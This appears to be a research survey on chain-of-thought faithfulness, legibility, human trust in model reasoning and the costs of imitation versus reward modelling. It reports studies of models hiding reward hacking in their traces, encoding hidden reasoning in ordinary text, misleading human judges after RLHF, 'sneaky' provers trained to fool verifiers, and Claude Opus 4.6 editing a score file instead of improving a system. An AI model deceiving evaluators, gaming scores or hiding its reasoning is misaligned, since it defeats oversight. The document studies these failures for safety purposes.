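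*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. When the researchers sampled more traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose sharply for hints attributed to a professor, but hardly at all for hints in metadata. They take this as evidence that the hint influences the reasoning every time, although the model only sometimes mentions it. Their measurements are unreliable, since the language model they used to detect mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. An incomplete trace is still a problem for process feedback, because a supervisor cannot correct an influence that the trace omits.

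### Answering subquestions separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used both kinds of test in 2023 to compare three ways of reasoning, one of which closely resembles the pineapple procedure. They had an early model from the AI company Anthropic answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model followed 14 worked examples in its prompt and received no further training for the experiment.

In the first method, the model wrote an ordinary reasoning trace. In the second, it wrote subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate call that did not include the original question, then combined the answers in a final call.

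| | Ordinary trace | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the trace | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate answering did best on both tests of faithfulness. A call given only "When was the band The Shins formed?" cannot adjust the date to suit the user's suggestion. The final call receives the whole question and can still answer without using the subanswers, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points. Writing subquestions in one text made the model rely more on its trace but also made it more vulnerable to the suggestion. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the calls separate, and the format of an expert's reasoning is not enough by itself.

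This is good evidence for the 2018 claim that imitating expert reasoning aids interpretability, as long as the finished system keeps its separate calls. Distilling those calls into a model that answers directly would remove the separation. The method was also about four points less accurate than an ordinary trace, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know whether further training would close the gap, and they tested only one model.

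### Hints that reasoning models do not mention

Models trained to reason at length seem to acknowledge the influence of cues more often than older models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. They also found some evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which would count against RRM if it holds more generally.

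Other hints gave lower rates. Chen, Benton and colleagues, including Leike, planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation did not indicate that it was complete.

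Chen, Benton and colleagues also tested whether rewarding correct answers would raise these rates. According to Young, the rates rose modestly, then levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Outcome training can therefore make traces somewhat more faithful overall, but they can still omit the reward hacking that a supervisor would most want to see.

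Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. All 12 models had undergone some reinforcement learning, so the range does not show whether copying or rewarding leads to more faithful traces. The rates also depend on the method used to judge the traces. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

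*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows the problem developing during training. The researchers rewarded a model for right answers to questions that came with a usually reliable hint. The model increasingly followed the hint even when the hint was wrong, but its traces rarely mentioned it. Four changes to the training procedure made the answer depend more on information that passed through the trace, and as a result the traces mentioned the hint substantially more often. One of the changes also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong. Developers may therefore be able to reward outcomes without losing so much information from the trace.

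Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning traces may remain highly informative for monitoring even if they do not exactly mirror the model's computation. Giving process feedback is harder than monitoring, because a supervisor has to correct the step that caused the problem, while a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong.

### Whether outcome rewards make the trace matter

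Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether models trained to get right answers come to rely on their traces. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after each token and forces the model to answer:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ<sub>k=1…T</sub> JS(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>T</sub>)

T is the length of the trace, and p<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If p<sub>k</sub> is 0.25 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on, CIR is about 0.12 out of a maximum of 0.69, with natural logarithms. If p<sub>k</sub> is 0.9 from the first token, CIR is zero, which suggests the model had settled on its answer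 before writing the trace.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The measure is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

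They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles whose answers a program can check. They used 40 kinds of puzzle for the main model, Qwen2.5-3B. Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of them. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

This is probably because the model could solve many of these puzzles without the trace. Yu and colleagues trained a second copy to answer without writing any reasoning. On the puzzles where both measures had ended low, this copy was about five points more accurate on average than the one that wrote traces. On the other puzzles, the copy that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. Rewarding a model for right answers does little to make it use its trace on a task it can do without one.

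### Two remedies and a failed one

Yu and colleagues chose eight kinds of puzzle on which both measures had fallen close to zero, including small sudokus and operations on grids of numbers. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to copy a few traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had asked to explain its steps as if teaching a student. These traces left out the final answers. The table shows approximate values after reinforcement learning.

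| Traces copied first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30% without copied traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. After copying 64 traces, the model wrote out each intermediate grid, where before it had given only a vague plan.

For the second remedy, Yu and colleagues added SR or CIR to the reward for a right answer, without using expert traces. Rewarding either measure generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised SR by repeating the question in its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers used a stricter version that removed any paraphrase of the question.

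Copying reasoning therefore made traces more faithful than rewarding answers alone did, which supports the 2018 expectation. But the second remedy shows that a reward can also make traces more faithful, so copying has an advantage only over one narrow kind of reward. The models were small, and the expert was a language model.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of policies that decide whether to act or abstain, rewarded a policy for relying on its reasoning and found no measurable improvement in faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the policy could earn this reward by depending on whether reasoning text was present, regardless of its content. CIR might have a similar weakness, since it also rewards a model for changing its answer when text is missing. The rise in SR makes this less likely in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because SR depends on what the trace contains. *Why2Speak* also found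 more variation between repeated training runs than between the different rewards, so a result from a single run is weak evidence.

Models that interpret images show the same drift. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the share of traces that were both correct and consistent with the answer often fell during reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers only when a consistent trace supported them helped preserve consistency. Measuring consistency shows how well the trace and answer agree, but not whether one caused the other.

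### Whether copied reasoning is more faithful

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning can copy reasoning steps without using them to reach its answer, because it learns to predict each piece of text from everything before it, including the question. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer, the model does not need the steps in between. Unused steps should be most common on easy questions. On a problem too long to solve without intermediate results, the answer has to depend more on what the model writes.

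Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, produced clear cases of this. They used rules to write short traces that classified a question and then picked out the relevant fact. They fine-tuned small models on either correct or deliberately wrong traces, always followed by the right answer. One question asked who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A Llama model trained on wrong traces cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

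The experiment shows that a model can learn to write steps it does not use, but it probably exaggerates how often this would happen in a model trained on a real expert's steps. Pairing wrong steps with right answers teaches a model to ignore its steps, whereas an expert's steps normally lead to the answer. Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, so a supervisor who checked only the steps would often have approved reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

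*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents more favourable evidence. They found that some Llama models quickly learned to earn full reward on their training questions with steps that did not justify the answers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on explicit reasoning traces before reinforcement learning made its steps support its answers better and helped it do well on new questions. Fine-tuning on finished solutions to the same problems did not help in this way.

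Rahman and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the steps logically support the answer. A model could choose an answer first and then write a sound argument for it, and that trace would pass their test but fail the test of altering a step. Checking only whether the answer is right is an even weaker test, and Chandra and colleagues conclude from their fine-tuning experiments that correctness is an unreliable guide to faithfulness.

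Neither these experiments nor Du and colleagues' test of human solutions trained a model on human experts' reasoning and then altered its traces or planted hints. The evidence that copying helps comes from models that copied other language models, and the 2018 claim about human experts has not been tested in this way.

### When the trace is not the whole process

Process feedback works best on a policy that writes its steps in plain language and depends on them for its answers. A supervisor can then mark a step, or write a better one for the policy to copy, and expect this to affect later decisions. Imitation and RRM can both use such feedback, so both benefit from a faithful trace.

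Some traces mix readable and unreadable content. R1-Zero's switches between languages are a mild case because a translator could read them. Ordinary sentences can also carry a second message, like the loan summaries whose tone encoded an applicant's nationality. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can hide reasoning in text this way. A supervisor can judge the visible argument but may approve a step without knowing what it does. One check is to paraphrase the trace and ask for the answer again. If the answer changes although the meaning has not, the original wording probably carried extra information. Penalising unwanted content in traces can also make them less informative.

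A policy can also reason without writing anything, by storing intermediate results in its internal vectors, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on. All language models do this to some extent. If a policy did all its reasoning this way, a supervisor would have no steps to grade, though RRM could still reward its results. Training on expert reasoning could still help, because text that a model learns from can influence its processing even when it no longer writes that text. But readers would lose the written reasoning that was supposed to make imitation more interpretable.

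### Reading part of the internal process

Researchers can now read some of these unwritten steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens and applies it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, the method measures how small changes in the internal vector affect the words the model might produce at that point or later, then averages these effects over 1,000 prompts. Applying the average to a new vector gives a ranked list of words for concepts the model is in a position to mention.

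Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This is the altered-step test applied to a step that the model never wrote. Across 50 similar prompts, the replacement produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens can also show longer chains, such as 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

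Such readings could give an evaluator reasons to reject a result that looks good. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead of improving the system. As it entered the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output. An RRM assistant could use the lens to interpret a new agent's internals for the user. The lens takes little compute because it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer.

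The lens gives an incomplete picture. The basic version can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. The model can also do well-practised tasks without using the patterns the lens detects. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They therefore do not claim that the lens would reveal every harmful plan, and a habit that training had strongly reinforced might not show up.

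Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to influence unwritten steps through written ones. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in conversations without interruptions. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens's output, and removing the corresponding patterns undid much of the improvement. This is a kind of process feedback that works through text about the reasoning, without rewarding the lens's readings. They do not know how broadly it works, and they tested it on general principles, not on an expert's method for solving a problem.

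Developers could instead reward a policy directly for acceptable readings. Training would then push the policy to produce those readings whether or not its reasoning had improved. Hubinger saw the same danger in approval based on inspection.

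## Studies of human readers and warranted trust

Even a trace that shows exactly how a model decided is useful only if it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Clear steps can make people feel confident without improving their judgement. Such confidence would not support the 2018 argument for imitating experts, because Leike and colleagues used "trust" to mean confidence based on evidence.

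Felt trust is how confident a reader is in a system. Trust is warranted when that confidence is high for the system's right answers and low for its wrong ones. Suppose two people each check 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One confidently accepts them all. The other accepts 70 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones. The first person's verdicts are correct 80% of the time and the second's 86%, a small difference. But if a developer used their verdicts as rewards, the first person would reward every wrong answer and the second only one in five.

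### Readers' ratings of four kinds of trace

The traces that people find clearest may not be the best ones for a model to copy. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about events that overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of training trace:

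- traces by DeepSeek-R1 that had led to right answers
- summaries of R1's traces by GPT-4o-mini, in under 100 words
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, based on R1's traces
- correct traces that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts

R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct traces were among the worst for training.

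Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 25 people for each kind of trace, and each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers call the figures below medians, though values such as 4.84 look more like means.

| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
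| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

R1's traces were therefore the best training data in most cases but the hardest to read. A developer who trained a model only on traces that people found clear might get a less accurate model. This evidence comes from small models on a single, fairly easy task.

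The ratings are closer to felt trust than to warranted trust, because the raters did not have to find errors. A reader can follow every step of an argument without noticing that one is wrong. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve the model, and writing separate explanations for users. These explanations would be easier to read, but they would not be the steps that the model wrote before answering.

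### Errors that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured both how much readers trusted a model and how well they found errors in its reasoning. They showed each of 800 crowd workers one example of a model judging whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in many of the reasoning traces. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

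| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers trusted the reasoning less when it contained a contradiction or an invented detail. But about 60% of readers failed to report an omission, which was the most common kind of error in traces that models wrote without tampering. Readers' trust also correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with the verdict.

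Confident wording made the odds of a reader reporting an error about 40% lower but left trust ratings almost unchanged. A developer who only asked people how much they trusted the system would have missed this effect. Park and colleagues chose moral judgements as a particularly hard test because readers have strong opinions about them and no answer key. People may do better on questions with checkable answers.

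### Training a model to be easy to check

One way to help readers is to train the model to write solutions they can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, including Leike, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if readers can fully understand it and would spot any error. The definition covers the written solution, not how the model found it.

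The researchers used a strong model, the prover, to write solutions and a much weaker one, the verifier, to score them. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement learning to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so.

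The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a group of solutions to the same problem. If V′ was positive, the solution earned V′ when it matched the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −V′ when it did not. All other solutions earned −1. For example, a correct solution with V′ = 0.8 earned 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions then became part of the verifier's training data, so the prover needed new ways to mislead it in the next round.

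In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a mathematics problem. They could reliably judge solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations but was comparatively weak at mathematics. Training the model only for right answers made it much more accurate, but it also began solving each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions.

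The prover-verifier game kept the helpful solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's, but achieved only about half the improvement in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

This experiment measured warranted trust, because the contractors had to decide whether solutions were right. But their overall accuracy can rise just because the model makes fewer mistakes, unless researchers balance the numbers of right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions meant to convince are a harder test, and people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. That result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws.

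Another version of the experiment rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary reward modelling. Human accuracy did not change significantly from round to round, but this result has the same flaws as the pilot. In every version, the verifier learned from problems with known answers, and most of the tasks meant for RRM don't have them.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), trains one model to find right answers and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The translations seemed easier to check and did not reduce accuracy, but the researchers left tests with human readers for future work.

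### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reward modelling applied to people's judgements, without the assistants that help evaluators in recursive reward modelling. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge models' answers before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the models had learned to imitate written answers or programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

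| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right. By this measure, training increased people's trust in the models but made that trust less warranted.

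Later work casts doubt on the size of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument without being able to check whether the argument was true.

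They repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing information. Their results don't support so strong a claim, because when they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the hacking did not return. They did not repeat the tests with human judges.

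*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting text is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. The critics also found shortened inputs in the programming experiment, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore stronger evidence than the results for passages.

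Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues both provide an indirect comparison of imitation and reward. Each team started with a model that had learned from written examples, and people judged its output more accurately before reward training than after. This supports the 2018 expectation of greater trust, but Wen and colleagues' result may also reflect how easy their starting model's errors were to spot, since it often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. A more capable imitator might make more convincing mistakes. Neither team trained a model on experts' unspoken steps or gave the judges AI assistants, so neither tested the two 2018 proposals against each other.

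### Expert readers

The evidence from medicine is mixed on whether experts, who can compare an explanation's steps with their own knowledge, use explanations better than crowd workers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases. One group had no help, while the others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

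Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. But GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (16 cases out of 20, compared with 15), so part of the benefit came from better advice. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning in an analysis that controlled for whether the advice was correct. The benefit was not significant in another analysis, which was limited to cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format. Spitzer and colleagues note that this limit excluded cases in which help might have mattered most.

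Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong diagnoses do not clearly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time when it came without, depending on whether the model's brief comments were correct. They followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it headed a list of five possibilities (63.3% or 80.0%). These comparisons are imprecise because each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, but they suggest that the reasoning mainly helped radiologists accept good advice.

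Citations had a similar but more dangerous effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). With a language model's help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they disagreed with the model and its advice was right, they adopted it 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When its advice was wrong, they failed to resist it 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% with one.

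Citations therefore narrowed the gap between how often physicians accepted right and wrong advice, from 26 percentage points to 12. Physicians could still get more diagnoses right with citations, even while becoming worse at telling when to trust the model. If exactly one of the two, physician or model, was right in each disagreement, these rates imply that citations would raise average accuracy as long as the model was right in more than 57% of disagreements. The comparison isn't a clean test of citations, though, because the physicians themselves decided whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

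*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises earlier medical studies with similar results. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### People as evaluators in recursive reward modelling

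People who check facts in AI output do work much like that of RRM's human evaluators. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants for this work at Google DeepMind. The assistants made people more accurate, but people relied on them too much when shown an explanation, a confidence level and a verdict. People's trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. In the physicians' study, by contrast, the sources came with an answer. Evidence may help most when people see it before the model's conclusion, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

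Readable reasoning seems to help people judge answers when they can check the important steps in the time available, as with a short maths solution. When they cannot, it can make them more likely to agree with the model whether it is right or wrong. This is a serious problem for RRM because evaluators' judgements become the reward. If evaluators overlook missing steps and report fewer errors in confident writing, as Park and colleagues' readers did, a policy could earn more reward by leaving out weak points and sounding certain. An imitating policy gets no such reward, but its users can make the same mistakes.

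RRM's assistants should therefore look for omissions as well as mistakes in an answer. Assistants that write critiques already help people find hidden flaws, though people still miss many of them. Developers can test whether this help produces warranted trust by mixing known wrong answers into the set people evaluate and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept. They would need to repeat the test during training with the policy's latest errors, since people who can spot an early model's mistakes may miss a later model's.

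## Costs and the choices of AI developers

A developer who trains a model pays for expert labour and computation. A training method's economic competitiveness depends on these two costs and on how capable the model is. Cheap labels are poor value if the model is weak, so an expensive method can still be competitive if no cheaper one reaches the same capability.

### What an expert's time buys

Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert needs three hours to solve a problem and write out every step, and 20 minutes to judge someone else's result. One demonstration then takes as long as nine judgements, so 900 hours of expert time produces either 300 demonstrations or 2,700 judgements. Demonstrations are the better use of that time only if a model learns more from one of them than from nine judgements.

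Small changes in the task can shift this ratio a lot. If an AI assistant halves the time an expert needs to judge a result, a demonstration costs the same as 18 judgements, though the developer must also pay to run the assistant. If errors are so hard to find that a judgement takes two hours, the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio was about 3.6 for Wu and colleagues' book passages, and comparisons became the better purchase only after about the first 10,000 demonstrations.

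The ratio also leaves out how many judgements a method needs. In reinforcement learning, every attempt by the policy needs a score, and a training run can easily produce 100,000 attempts. An expert who spent 20 minutes on each would need about 33,000 hours, or more than 18 working years. No developer would pay for that, so RRM is affordable only if the reward model can learn from a small sample of expert judgements.

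Developers seldom publish what they pay experts, so outsiders can compare hours and numbers of examples more easily than total costs. Pan and colleagues describe human labelling as expensive and say that judgements by AI models cost far less. They warn that model judges have biases, such as scoring an answer higher because it resembles their own text or because of its position in a list. A developer who replaces experts with models therefore saves money but may reward the wrong things.

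### Learning from written feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how small the sample can be, using two tasks that no program can check. In one, the model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment.

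An expert wrote detailed feedback on some of the output and gave each piece a score. A reward model built from the same model as the policy learned from this feedback and scored the rest. Training repeated three steps:

1. The policy trained against the reward model.
2. The researchers collected new expert feedback on the policy's latest output. In some versions they did this at fixed intervals, and in others when the expert's scores began to fall.
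3. They updated the reward model with the new feedback and resumed training.

Ye and Benton first had the expert score everything. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of this gain the cheaper methods recovered. Recovering 80% of the gain on stories, for example, means improving by about 31 points.

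| How the reward model used the expert's feedback | Task | Share of the gain recovered | Saving in expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Stories | 8% | – |
| Not at all | Research plans | 39% | – |
| Rules or examples in its prompt | Stories | Up to 35% | About 50-fold |
| Rules or examples in its prompt | Research plans | Up to 35% | About 30-fold |
| Fine-tuning on less feedback | Stories | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
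| Fine-tuning on more feedback | Stories | 100% | 3-fold |
| Fine-tuning | Research plans | 100% | 10-fold |

On research plans, a reward model that had learned nothing from the expert did slightly better, so the 30-fold saving there is not a real gain. The fine-tuning results are more impressive. At an invented figure of 20 minutes per judgement, a tenfold saving would reduce 33,000 hours to 3,300, which is still almost two years' full-time work for one expert on a single task. Detailed written feedback would probably take longer than 20 minutes.

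The expert's reasons were more useful than the scores. Ye and Benton trained one reward model for stories on scores alone, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. After every update, the policy learned to exploit this reward model within 200 training steps. Another version of the reward model received only the written feedback and recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as a version that received both.

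This result brings the two 2018 proposals closer together. In the most direct form of fine-tuning, the reward model learned to imitate the expert's whole assessment of a story, including the reasoning that led to the score, and the policy then learned to write stories from the resulting reward. A developer may therefore get more from three hours of an expert's time by asking for nine explained judgements than for nine bare scores or one demonstration. However, Ye and Benton's baselines do not include a policy that copied the expert's own stories or plans.

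Checking the reward model also took expert time. In the versions that put feedback in the prompt, most of the expert judgements were used to detect when the policy had started to exploit the reward model and to choose between prompts. Ye and Benton estimate that measuring how well a reward model agrees with the expert takes around 1,000 judgements. A single good measurement was not enough, because agreement declined as the policy trained, and the expert's scores sometimes fell even while agreement was still positive.

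Some of the saving came from replacing labour with computation. In the prompt-based experiments on stories, the researchers tried 20 prompts, kept the best three and averaged six gradings of each story. Giving the expert the stories on which the reward model was most uncertain, or differed most from the expert, worked no better than picking stories at random. Lightman and colleagues found a clear benefit from careful selection in mathematics, so the value of selection probably depends on the task and on how the reward model learns.

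The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. People may judge less consistently and would write shorter feedback. The expert was also much more capable than the policy, whereas RRM was motivated by the case where the policy is more capable than the expert. Ye and Benton say they were studying work that people can still judge but that models produce too fast for people to keep up with. They ran each method only once or twice. The expert judged the research plans only on paper, so a high score shows that a plan looked good, not that the experiment would have worked.

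### What published recipes combine

Published recipes for training reasoning models usually combine copying and rewarding. DeepSeek-R1's training, for instance, alternated between the two. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe for a model that can search the web, run code and read files, images and audio.

1. **Copying.** DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote solutions to a wide range of questions, and the researchers kept about 55,600 that ended in the right answer. Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce them.
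2. **Training a judge.** Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, analysed attempts by several models, criticised each one and gave it a score from 0 to 1. A second copy of Qwen3-8B learned to do the same, first by imitating 28,000 of these judgements and then by reinforcement learning on another 90,000.
3. **Rewarding.** The policy trained by reinforcement learning, using a set of 709,000 questions with known answers.

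The reward for each attempt was

R = R<sub>rule</sub> + 0.3 · R<sub>model</sub>

where R<sub>rule</sub> depends on whether the final answer is right and R<sub>model</sub> is the judge's score for the whole attempt. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer can never earn more than 0.3, however good the reasoning looks. Among wrong answers, though, an attempt that searched sensibly and slipped at the end might earn 0.24, while one that went wrong immediately might earn 0.03. A reward for the answer alone would treat the two as equal failures.

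In the strongest version, the policy also read the judge's criticism and tried each question again, and training used both attempts. The finished model works without the judge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 29.0% |
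| Original model, allowed to revise after criticism | 25.2% | 35.5% |
| Trained without the judge | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Trained with the judge's scores | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| Trained with the judge's scores and criticism | 43.7% | 46.2% |

On WebWalkerQA, nearly all the improvement came without the judge. On GAIA, the scores alone added only 2.9 percentage points, or about three questions, since the text-only part has about 100. The scores and criticism together added almost ten points. This larger gain fits Ye and Benton's finding that written reasons are more useful than numbers, although Fan and colleagues gave the criticism to the policy, while Ye and Benton used criticism to train a reward model.

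In this recipe, language models wrote the demonstrations and the judgements used to train the judge. People contributed indirectly, through the existing question sets and the data used to train the teacher models. Fan and colleagues trained their policy and judge on eight GPUs. They avoided scoring each step separately because, they say, labelling steps is too expensive and such scores are easy to exploit.

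The largest companies publish less detail, but what they do publish supports the same conclusion. OpenAI describes goal-oriented reinforcement learning as one of the two main classes of method now used for alignment training, and says that AI usually evaluates the model's actions. Human judges, who were central to the 2018 proposal, now mostly write instructions for model judges and check some of their work.

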